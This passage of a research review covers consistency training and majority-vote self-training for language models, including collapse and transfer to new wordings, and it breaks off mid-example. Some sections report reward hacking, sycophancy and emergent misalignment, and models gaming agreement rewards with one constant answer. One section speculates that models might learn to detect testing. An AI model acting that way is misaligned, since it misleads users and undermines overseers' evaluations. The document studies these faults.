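Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model should be trained on its own answers to ignore wording. Standard training scores each reply separately, but some faults appear only when replies are compared. For example, a model that agrees with whatever each user believes may give a plausible reply every time. The fault becomes visible when one compares its replies to two users with opposite opinions who ask the same question.

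They propose scoring sets of replies with a consistency function, φ. For two paraphrases, φ is 0 if the answers are equivalent and −1 if they are not. The average of φ over pairs of paraphrases is the agreement rate minus 1, so maximising it maximises agreement. Other definitions of φ can require that a model's answers do not contradict one another, or that its description of its own behaviour matches what it does.

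Pres and colleagues give several reasons to train models for consistency. Developers are running short of new text to train on, and consistency training often needs no outside answers. Existing models can do much of the scoring, because judging whether two replies match is easier than writing a correct one. A model that behaves predictably and gives consistent explanations would also be easier to audit, which might justify some loss of accuracy in sensitive uses.

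The second of these arguments is weaker for factual questions. Matching answers are easier to check than correct ones because the check establishes less, and two identical wrong answers pass it. Pres and colleagues recognise a related problem. A model could avoid contradictions by giving cautious, unhelpful replies to everything. They therefore recommend keeping an ordinary training objective, L, and maximising

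L + λE[φ],

where E[φ] is the average consistency score and λ sets its weight. L can reward agreement with checked answers or keep the model close to its original behaviour. The losses of swarm distillation and Flip-Flop Consistency contain no such term. Those methods rely on training few parameters and stopping at the right time.

Pres and colleagues do not want models to be perfectly consistent, warning that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it should respond to context. They treat the size of this problem as an open question. For example, a model trained to ignore small changes in wording might also ignore the year in a question about a Nobel Prize.

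They also discuss a more speculative risk. Strong pressure to behave the same way in all circumstances might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it detect when someone is testing it. They consider this a reason to test carefully, not a decisive objection.

A separate consistency term may add little when checked answers are available. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* that one such term rarely did better than training on varied templates with the right answers, and that its effect did not carry over to new tasks.

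## When does training on the majority answer reinforce errors?

Training on the majority answer reinforces an error when the model's most common answer is wrong and nothing it learns from other questions corrects it. Most of the evidence comes from methods that sample many answers to a single prompt. The same argument applies to majorities across different wordings of a question, but few studies have tested that case.

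### Learning from repeated votes

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which needs questions but no answers, so a model can train on the same questions it will be tested on. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. A program then picks 32 of the responses and gives a reward of 1 to those with that answer and 0 to the rest. Training makes the rewarded responses more probable, and the updated model's responses determine the pseudo-labels in the next round.

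Training on the majority answer can raise accuracy substantially. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. The original model's majority answers were right on only 66.4 percent of the MATH-500 problems, so the trained model did more than copy them. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

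The AIME result is surprising because only 37 percent of the pseudo-labels were right at the start, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Suppose ten responses contain nine different wrong answers, one of which appears twice. The two matching responses wrongly get a reward, but the other eight correctly get none. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

Lucky hits depend on the model giving varied wrong answers, but training makes its answers more alike. If nine of the ten responses later give the same wrong answer, those nine are rewarded incorrectly. If the tenth response is right, it is incorrectly denied a reward, so all ten rewards are wrong.

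### Wrong favourites and unlucky samples

Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a pseudo-label can be wrong. The answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples may be wrong. Or that answer may be right but, by chance, not be the most common one in a small sample.

Consider a question with two possible answers, where each sample is right with probability ρ. Let B be 1 if the favourite is wrong (ρ below ½) and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the favourite. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

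U = B + (1 − 2B)V,

which equals V when the favourite is right and 1 − V when it is wrong. With m independent samples,

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

so the effect of chance shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The table compares a model that is right 60 percent of the time with one that is right 40 percent of the time.

| Samples | Upper limit on V | Wrong pseudo-label, model right 60% of the time | Wrong pseudo-label, model right 40% of the time |
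|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 40% | 60% |
| 15 | 74% | 21% | 79% |
| 33 | 52% | 12% | 88% |
| 65 | 27% | 5% | 95% |
| 129 | 8% | 1% | 99% |

Extra samples help the first model but hurt the second, because the second model's most likely answer is wrong and wins the vote more reliably as the sample grows. Both models' votes split about 60 to 40, so someone without the answer key can't tell from the split whether the majority answer is right. A more lopsided vote wouldn't tell them either.

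When a question has many possible answers, the right one can get the most votes with less than half of the total. A model that is right 40 percent of the time will usually produce the right pseudo-label if its errors are spread over many different answers. But if 50 percent of its responses give the same wrong answer, more samples will make the wrong pseudo-label more likely.

### From samples to wordings

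The same split applies to a vote across wordings, with ρ as the average probability of a right answer over all the wordings. A model might be right 40 percent of the time under the original wording of a two-answer question but 60 percent of the time on average across wordings. A vote over repeated samples from the original wording would tend to produce a wrong pseudo-label, while a vote across many wordings would tend to produce the right one. The reverse can happen if the original wording is unusually favourable. For a stable error, both votes give the wrong answer.

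The exponential limit applies less well to varied wordings because it assumes independent draws. Meeting that assumption would require picking each wording at random from a large pool, but the studies of templates used small fixed sets. Taking more samples under each template reduces the noise within that template but does not correct for an unrepresentative set.

One method, *Co-rewarding* (2025), trains a model to give the same answer to a question and to rephrased versions of it. Wang and colleagues compared an early version of this method with ordinary test-time reinforcement learning on five models and six benchmarks. Training collapsed in three of the 30 combinations under each method, so rephrasing did not make collapse less common.

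Both methods also reduced accuracy sharply without causing a full collapse. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 39.5 percent before training to 10.9 percent with ordinary voting and 10.8 percent with rephrased questions. Wrong majority answers probably do not explain the whole loss, because Wang and colleagues' own method also learns from the model's answers and raised accuracy to 45.3 percent.

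### Rising agreement, falling accuracy

Wang and colleagues followed one collapse in detail. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME25, where its initial accuracy was only 0.8 percent. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training. The average share of responses that gave the majority answer rose to nearly 100 percent, while accuracy fell to zero. Because the model had little accuracy to lose, the clearer result is that agreement rose without the answers improving. All four methods they tried with this model and dataset collapsed.

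A model can also lose substantial gains it has already made, as Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) were among the first to report in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. At its best, training on majority answers roughly doubled the original accuracy. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 hard competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while training with checked answers kept improving the model beyond that point.

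When the model collapsed, the reward based on agreement jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always match the majority. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) give the simple example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem and gets full marks from a majority vote.

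The damage from collapse seems to vary between training runs. *Co-rewarding* reports that models trained on majority answers performed about as well on programming and general knowledge after collapsing in mathematics as they had before. Their reasoning stayed mostly orderly, but they put a wrong answer in the final-answer box. Shafayat and colleagues' model instead wrote near-random text.

Shafayat and colleagues saw no fall in accuracy when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, even though the model came to give the same answer every time to nearly every problem. They suggest that once all the responses to a problem agree, the votes no longer give a useful signal, so training effectively stops. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the model can earn reward by becoming more consistent. The AIME25 collapse shows that training on a small set can still fail, especially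 when the model starts with almost no right answers.

### When does an answer become locked in?

The majority answer is wrong more often on harder questions. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of wrong majorities rose sharply with benchmark difficulty. Training on the majority answer therefore helps less on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

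On close questions, chance decides early in training which answer wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Race Is Decided Early!* with multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They counted an answer as locked in once its probability reached 95 percent. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached this point, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of them.

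In their simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and two answers start well ahead of the rest. Let g be the initial gap between the two leaders' scores, η the size of each training step and s a constant that reflects the randomness of the votes. For small steps, the runner-up wins with probability

1 − Φ(g / (s√η)),

with Φ defined as before. If g equals s√η, the runner-up wins 16 percent of the time. Making the training steps a quarter as large halves the noise, and the runner-up then wins only 2.3 percent of the time. Smaller steps therefore protect the initial leader, whether or not it is right.

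In a real network, the answers share parameters, so training that lowers the score of a third answer can also lower the score of one of the leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to predict which answer would win. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, even when 64 questions shared the same parameters. But the predictions do not show whether the winning answer is correct. The experiments also used single-token answers with no written reasoning, so the winner may be harder to predict for long solutions.

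When the vote margin between answers is small, the model's answer changes most easily under rewording, and a few early votes can make training settle on one answer. A large initial lead usually survives training, so if the model already favors a wrong answer strongly, it comes to give that answer even more consistently.

### Why wrong votes can still help

A wrong pseudo-label does less harm than this single-question account suggests, because a model trains on many questions at once. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own label, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

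Whether wrong labels do harm therefore depends on how their effects add up. Each label pushes the model's parameters in some direction. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred times one push, but in unrelated directions they mostly cancel and add up to only about ten times one push. If correct labels share a direction and wrong ones do not, a large enough batch moves the model the right way even when many of its labels are wrong.

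Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority answers with the update from checked answers, using the same responses for both. They measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After correcting for noise from the choice of questions, they found a cosine of about 1 in all five models.

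They also deliberately corrupted the correct rewards. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they reversed a random 20 percent, but fell to 0.29 when they chose the same share using a rule based on response length. At about 30 percent, the rule-based errors pushed the model slightly away from the correct direction, with a cosine of −0.13.

Training on majority answers can even correct a wrong majority. Before training, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 updates on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce. Only 4.4 percent of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

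Training on checked answers still gave better results than training on majority answers. On all of MATH-500, the majority answer was right 74.7 percent of the time before training, 77.2 percent after training on majority answers, and 84.5 percent after training on checked answers. The two updates point in nearly the same direction at each step, but the small differences add up, and Wilson and colleagues found that they did so slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

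These results are compatible with the reports of collapse. Wilson and colleagues' 20 updates covered about 5,000 questions, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model had trained on at least 6,400 before its accuracy peaked on DAPO. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when a model returns to the same questions until errors accumulate. The AIME25 run repeated its questions in this way, making 240 passes through 30 problems.

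Voting across wordings could weaken the cancellation. A batch with five wordings of each of 50 questions contains 250 prompts but only 50 separate pseudo-labels, and the five copies of a wrong label are likely to push the model in similar directions. Templates can also bias the answers to many questions in the same way, such as toward "yes". Weaker cancellation may help explain some of Flip-Flop Consistency's failures, although nobody seems to have measured the directions of its errors.

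### Discounting and checking the votes

One remedy is to trust small majorities less. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *RESTRAIN* that majority answers were much less often right when few responses agreed on them. Their method, also called RESTRAIN, makes three changes to ordinary voting:

- Every answer that appears counts as a possible pseudo-label, with a weight that grows with its share of the votes.
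- If even the most common answer has too few votes, training makes all the responses to that question less probable.
- Questions on which the original model disagreed with itself have less influence throughout training.

Qwen3-4B averaged 38.0 percent accuracy over six benchmarks before training. After training on about 14,000 DAPO problems, it averaged 42.2 percent with ordinary majority voting, 51.0 percent with RESTRAIN and 51.4 percent with checked answers. RESTRAIN's gain over majority voting was smaller for a second model, which reached 30.6 percent with majority voting, 35.8 percent with RESTRAIN and 39.6 percent with checked answers.

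*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues for using the whole distribution of answers, because a majority vote discards the information in minority answers. But discounting mainly protects against small, unreliable majorities. RESTRAIN gives the most influence to questions on which nearly all responses agree, so it would still reinforce a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Wang and colleagues say that their method, which makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, likewise targets chance variation, not cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

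Another approach is to limit how far training can run. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse by taking all the pseudo-labels from the original model, and by training only on the third of the questions with the largest majorities. But in the RESTRAIN comparison, these remedies raised average accuracy only to 43.1 and 42.8 percent, barely above ordinary voting. Shafayat and colleagues also showed that a developer can stop training near peak accuracy by monitoring a small set of problems with checked answers, for which they used 1 percent of DAPO, or about 170 problems.

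TTRL-Guard monitors the votes for signs that the right answer is disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce self-reinforcing errors, but notes that the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

Tools can supply the missing outside evidence. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model turns the calculations in each response into a short program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes. Suppose six responses answer 12 and four answer 15, and the only responses that pass the check are two of those answering 15. If a response that passes counts as five votes, 15 wins by 12 votes to 6.

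Training on checked votes improved on ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, accuracy was 7.7 percent before training, 15.8 percent with ordinary voting and 20.8 percent with checked votes. The checks were right only about three-quarters of the time, so ignoring every response that failed a check worked less well than giving extra weight to those that passed. With a very weak checking model, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under ordinary voting.

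The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Ordinary voting lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 percent, while votes checked by a logic solver raised it to 78.5 percent. Such a check can overturn even a large wrong majority if some responses contain the right answer, but many factual questions have no comparable tool.

### Does consistency reinforce bad behaviour too?

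The same concern applies to a model's behavior. Africa and Mani tested 108 models in total for sycophancy, reward hacking and two other faults.

| Fault | What the model does | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Behaves badly in general after training on narrow examples, such as risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
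| Spurious correlation | Relies on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions "ambiance" | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer | 25% |

Africa and Mani tested seven methods, none of which is a plain majority vote. In the one closest to a test of prompt variants, the model responds in ordinary text, with step-by-step reasoning, and in JSON, and the response is kept for training only if the ordinary version agrees with at least one of the other two. This method reduced emergent misalignment in 76 percent of runs but, like the other six, increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it.

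Africa and Mani derive a condition for when selecting responses makes a fault worse. Suppose a method generates k responses, scores them and trains on the highest-scoring one. If higher-scoring responses are more likely to show the fault, selection amplifies it, and the effect grows with k. If they are less likely to show it, selection reduces it.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses get a high score and half a low one, and the fault appears in 60 percent of the high-scoring responses and 40 percent of the low-scoring ones. A random response shows the fault half the time. The best of three has a high score with probability 7/8, so it shows the fault 57.5 percent of the time. As k increases, this rate approaches 60 percent.

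In the experiments, scores and faults were usually only weakly related. One large model showed reward hacking in 47 to 56 percent of responses across the whole range of scores, so selection should have made little difference. Reward hacking fell about as much without selection as with it, or more. Africa and Mani conclude that replacing the original training data with the model's own text had a greater effect than choosing among its responses.

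That conclusion fits the decreases better than the increases. Sycophancy hardly changed without selection, but choosing the response in which the model was most confident raised it by 4.2 percentage points. Having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8 points. Selecting responses with a separate model trained to judge quality also increased sycophancy, so the cause may be selection in general rather than consistency.

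The starting model also mattered. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards.

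## Does the trained stability carry over to unfamiliar wordings?

Training for consistency usually makes a model's answers steadier on new questions, but the gain is less reliable when the type of wording is also unfamiliar. Researchers have rarely checked whether the trained models still change their answers when an edit to the question changes the correct one.

A robust model gives the same answer to any rewording that keeps a question's meaning, including kinds of rewording absent from its training, and changes its answer when the meaning changes. A model that has memorised surface form links specific strings or sentence patterns to answers. Both can answer with full consistency on the prompts they trained on, so a tester needs other prompts to tell them apart.

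### A grid of tests

A test can use a question from the training data or a new one, and it can put that question in a trained format or a held-out format, meaning a template or type of rewording kept out of training. These two choices give four kinds of test. A fifth kind keeps the wording close to a training prompt but changes the right answer. Suppose a developer has trained a model to answer "Which planet has the shortest year?" with "Mercury".

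| Test | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained question, trained format | Which planet has the shortest year? | Mercury |
| Trained question, held-out format | Name the planet with the shortest year. | Mercury |
| New question, trained format | Which planet has the greatest mass? | Jupiter |
| New question, held-out format | Name the planet with the greatest mass. | Jupiter |
| Changed meaning | Which planet has the longest year? | Neptune |

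A model that has memorised this one string will pass the first test but may fail the others. A model that can handle only the phrasing "Which planet has ...?" would do well on new questions in that format and badly in both rows with the held-out format. A real test would put many questions and several formats in each cell, and compare agreement and accuracy before and after training.

The last prompt differs from the training prompt by one word. A model that responds to overall resemblance will answer "Mercury" both to this prompt and to every paraphrase of the original question, so its high agreement would not reveal the fault.

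Accuracy matters in the other cells too, since a model that names Mercury whatever the question has perfect agreement in all four.

### New questions, familiar kinds of rewording

Most of the evidence for transfer comes from new questions whose rewordings resemble those used in training. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, had GPT-4 write four paraphrases of each question using fixed techniques, such as swapping in synonyms or changing the sentence structure. GPT-4 answered each paraphrase and shortened its answers to a word or two. It then chose the best answer to each paraphrase from a list that also included the known right answer. The researchers trained smaller models on the resulting question-answer pairs.

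Raj and colleagues used a classifier to score how far the answers to different wordings of a question implied one another. On the tenth of TruthfulQA that they kept out of training, Llama 3 8B scored 0.216 before training. The score rose to 0.270 when training updated only added parameters (LoRA) and to 0.531 when it updated every parameter.

Much of the larger gain did not depend on Chain of Guidance, since training every parameter without its data raised the score to 0.501. Fine-tuning may have raised the score by giving answers a more uniform style, which makes them easier to match. To check for this, Raj and colleagues had people mark the answers of Llama 2 7B as right or wrong. Both answers in a pair were right 32.6 percent of the time before training, 32.5 percent after ordinary LoRA training and 34.7 percent after LoRA training with Chain of Guidance data. The method therefore seems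 to have produced a small but real improvement.

The source of the training answers also mattered. Llama 3 8B's consistency rose only from 0.216 to 0.225 when it trained on Chain of Guidance data it had generated itself. Training on a larger mix of four question sets raised it from 0.195 to 0.251 with the model's own data and to 0.305 with GPT-4's. The runs on self-generated data are the closest Raj and colleagues come to training a model on its own answers, although the list of options still included the right one.

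*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) tested the same part of the grid with multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every training and test question. Choi then used supervised fine-tuning to teach three smaller models to restate a question, write a paraphrase of it and check that the same option was still correct.

For each question, Choi measured accuracy under the original wording and the two paraphrases, shuffling the options eight ways each time. The consistency score is

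XParaCon = −log₂(s),

where s is the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averaged over questions. A score of 2.186 therefore means a typical spread of 22 percentage points. The table converts each score back into that spread.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Spread across wordings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
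| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

The spread narrowed in five of the six rows, but consistency and accuracy did not always improve together. On the mathematics questions, Llama's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell by 5.3 points, and Mistral's became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

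Training may explain only part of these gains. Choi prompted the trained models to write a paraphrase and check their answer against it, but gave the untrained models an ordinary prompt. The choice of questions also favoured Llama. Choi kept only those on which the untrained Llama-3.1-8B was right in all eight option orders under one or two of the three wordings. Almost any change to a model would make it look steadier on questions chosen because its answers to them were unstable. Llama's spread fell by about 6 points, while the spread for the other two models never changed by more than 2.

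### New tasks and new templates

Frederic Sadrieh's 2026 master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tests two cells of the grid with the same trained models. Sadrieh fine-tuned four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the checked answers from 48 datasets. One test put new questions from those datasets into the templates used in training. The other used 11 unfamiliar tasks with their own templates, drawn from the same 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues used to test swarm distillation.

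For each question, Sadrieh calculated the variance of the score across templates, then averaged these variances over questions. The average excludes questions that the model fails under every template, because their zero variance would make consistent failure look like robustness.

When a model trains on many templates at once, the templates can push the same parameter in opposite directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates did so on 57 percent of the parameters. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, finds the direction with the greater total push for each parameter and averages only the templates that agree with it. On the unfamiliar tasks, it roughly halved the variance of the two small models with little loss of accuracy. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

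This is the clearest evidence that stability can carry over to unfamiliar templates, but not all of the newly stable answers were correct. Sadrieh examined six cause-and-effect questions on which an ordinarily trained model's answers had varied most. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, and at least one of those answers was wrong. The variance measure cannot detect this harm. A question that goes from sometimes right to always wrong drops out of the average, which can improve the model's score.

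Comparing the average accuracy of each template would also miss much of the sensitivity. Suppose that one template gets only the first of two questions right and another gets only the second right. Both templates have 50 percent accuracy, yet the correctness of both answers depends on the template. Sadrieh measured this with

ρ = 1 − (gap between template averages) / (average gap within a question),

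where each gap is the difference between the best and worst template. In the example, ρ is 1. Across the models and datasets it averaged 0.54, so more than half of the variation within questions disappeared when Sadrieh compared only template averages.

Directly penalising disagreement transferred less well. PPCL, an earlier method that Sadrieh tested, penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between templates. In the Llama models, it produced smaller differences than any other method under the trained templates, but not on unfamiliar tasks. Under the trained templates, methods that produced smaller differences in output probabilities also tended to produce lower variance, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. On the unfamiliar tasks, the correlation was 0.13.

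Chain of Guidance also had mixed results outside its training data. Raj and colleagues trained models only on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question sets, using paraphrases generated by the same GPT-4 procedure. Consistency improved markedly when they trained every parameter. With LoRA, it rose slightly for Llama 3 and fell slightly for Llama 2.

Training brought almost no gain on a less familiar kind of rewording. When the researchers wrote adversarial versions of the held-out TruthfulQA questions, Llama 3 8B scored 0.375 before training and 0.371 after LoRA training with Chain of Guidance data. A second measure, based on a paraphrase detector, rose from 0.502 to 0.516. The first measure had agreed better with human judgements, so its result should carry more weight.

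More varied training helped in both studies. Raj and colleagues measured a consistency of 0.245 with two paraphrases per question, 0.261 with three and 0.270 with four. Sadrieh found that accuracy generally rose and variance fell as the number of training templates increased from one to about six per dataset, though each extra template added less than the one before. The advantage of multi-template over single-template training was larger when the test used the trained templates, so part of the benefit came from familiarity with them.

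### Knowing an answer in only one form

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an answer that it gives only when the question's wording is familiar. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) trained commercial models of the time on news too recent for them to know, with up to 30 passes over the questions. The table gives the accuracy of three OpenAI models after this training.

| Model | Training questions | Rephrased questions | Date changed |
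|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-4o learned the right answer, 103 degrees Fahrenheit, to a question about the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024. When the researchers rephrased the question, the model answered 93. When they used the original wording but changed the date to a future year, it answered 103 again, although no one could have known the temperature.

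GPT-4o mini's results show why testers need edits that change a question's meaning. Judged on the training questions and their rephrased versions alone, the model would seem almost perfectly robust to wording.

The low scores in the last column could mean that the models ignored the date, or that training had made them less likely to decline to answer. Declining was the correct response, but every training example had supplied a short answer. An edit that leads to a different known answer, such as changing "shortest" to "longest", would help distinguish these explanations. The rephrased test also changed the instructions and layout, so rewording may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

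The models had trouble using what they had learned, as well as recognising it when it was reworded. After training on facts about invented people, GPT-4o mini answered all the original questions correctly and 89 percent of the rephrased ones. But its accuracy on simple yes-or-no questions derived from those facts, such as whether a person weighed more than 150 pounds, rose only from 38 to 45 percent. On questions that compared two people, its accuracy fell from 37 to 30 percent.

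A model can also learn a sentence pattern rather than a whole sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concerns misleading links between syntax and subject area. If every history question in a training set began with "Who" and every chemistry question began with "What", a model could use the first word to guess the subject, then do badly on a chemistry question that begins with "Who". Developers who generate questions from templates could weaken this link by using every template for every subject. The paper therefore points to a test that paraphrasing alone does not provide, in which a familiar pattern appears with a subject new to that pattern.

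### Steady accuracy on familiar problems

A model's scores can keep rising on familiar types of problem while falling on less familiar ones. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first became a number in the second.

In one problem, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two-thirds of those are female, which makes 6 female Highland unicorns. That number is also the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's locker is 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cubic inches.

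Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on solutions it had written. For the first 100 steps, it improved on both the ordinary GSM8K problems and the joined problems. By 400 steps, it had improved further on the ordinary problems but become worse at the joined ones.

The same decline occurred after training on solutions written by people, so it does not show that training on self-generated text was the cause. Hosseini and colleagues had also checked the model's solutions and kept only those that reached the right answer. Joined problems require more reasoning and also have a new layout, so the result shows overfitting to a type of problem, but not necessarily to its wording.

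Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, describe a related pattern. Accuracy on new questions stays steady while the model finds the reference solutions to those questions less and less probable. They measure the improbability of a solution by its perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) log p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the whole solution and n is its length in tokens.

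Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 100,000 mathematics examples and saved after three and ten passes. The later version's perplexity on GSM8K was about 4.5 times as high, but its accuracy was slightly better.

| Measure | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K with a harmless opening added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less familiar benchmarks | 60.2% | 58.1% |
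| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |

The harmless openings were remarks such as a promise to work through the problem together. They lowered the earlier version's score by 1.5 points on average and the later version's by 4.0. The later version scored lower than the earlier one with each of the four openings, but only by 1 to 2 points, so the loss of robustness was modest. The change in calibration was clearer. Most of the later version's answers had confidence above 0.9, although about a quarter of its answers on the ordinary test were wrong.

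Ruan and colleagues explain this by how fine-tuning works. Each step makes the next token of the reference solution more probable and every alternative less probable, so ten passes can keep one route to the answer probable while making other valid routes very improbable. Training on a majority answer could have a similar effect because it also pushes the model repeatedly towards a single target. However, these experiments used checked solutions rather than majority answers.

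Ruan and colleagues partly reversed the damage by averaging the parameters of the two versions, which raised accuracy to 78.5 percent on GSM8K and 61.4 percent on the six less familiar benchmarks. They also warn against using accuracy on familiar validation questions to choose which version to keep, because this tends to favour later, over-memorised versions.

### Do models answer more consistently about sentences they have seen?

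One experiment seems to count against memorisation. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested whether models did better on sentences from their training data. They took conclusions from medical abstracts, some of them in The Pile, a large collection of training text, and others published too late to appear in it. The models had to classify each sentence and several paraphrases of it as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

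For the models trained on The Pile, accuracy on old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Their answers were also no more consistent across paraphrases of the old sentences than across paraphrases of the new ones. When the models had to choose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, they picked the original 24.8 percent of the time, which is about chance. The researchers interpret these results as evidence against memorisation.

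That conclusion is weak evidence about consistency training. The models may have seen each sentence only once or a few times, and Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that reliable memorisation can take more than 100 repetitions. The original abstracts also were not labelled with the category the model later had to name. Consistency training, by contrast, pairs a question with a target answer and may repeat the pair many times.

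The models' poor performance further weakens the result. Accuracy across the seven models ranged from 17.5 to 32.8 percent, while guessing among the four categories would give 25 percent. A model that cannot do the task is unlikely to show any benefit from having seen a sentence before.

The models also gave mostly the same wrong answer across paraphrases for 60 to 75 percent of the questions, depending on the model. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues suggest that these sentences are ambiguous. A model's preference for one category could produce the same pattern, especially in the models that gave all the categories nearly equal probabilities.

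### Cells without results

None of these studies completes the grid for one model. The gaps are largest for models trained on their own unchecked answers. Flip-Flop Consistency generally improved results on held-out templates, but those templates came from the same public collection as the training templates.

An important missing test would ask questions on which the model trained with a wrong majority answer, but in held-out formats. If the model gave the wrong answer in every new format, the training would have created an error that rewording could not reveal. If it gave that answer only in the trained formats, a tester could still expose the error by using unfamiliar ones. Wu and colleagues came closest when they taught models invented names for real functions and classes in a programming library. Three OpenAI models gave the invented name on 94 to 100 percent of the training questions,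 but on only 6 to 18 percent of questions that asked them to write code using it. However, the researchers supplied these false answers, and a wrong majority answer is one the model already favours. Writing code is also a bigger change than a new format.

The tests of consistency training also leave out edits that change the meaning, although suitable questions already exist. The larger training set for Chain of Guidance includes questions from AmbigQA, a collection of similar questions with different answers. One asks when *The Simpsons* first appeared as a short cartoon on another programme (April 19, 1987), and another asks when it began as a half-hour show (December 17, 1989). The consistency scores compare answers to paraphrases of one question, so they do not measure whether a trained model still gives the two questions different answers.

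*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* changed the task and the templates together when it tested unfamiliar tasks, so a failure could come from either change. Putting new questions from the trained tasks into held-out templates would isolate the effect of the wording.

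## Do changed answers still reveal errors after such training?

Training a model to give the majority answer to every variant of a question can leave its errors in place while removing the disagreement that used to reveal them. It is unclear how often this happens, because researchers have rarely measured how well agreement predicts errors both before and after such training.

### An invented example

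As an invented example, suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions, each in several variants. On 600 questions, the model gives the same answer to every variant, and that answer is right 90 percent of the time. On the other 400, its answers differ between variants. For these questions, the majority answer is right half the time, and the answer to a single variant is right 42 percent of the time.

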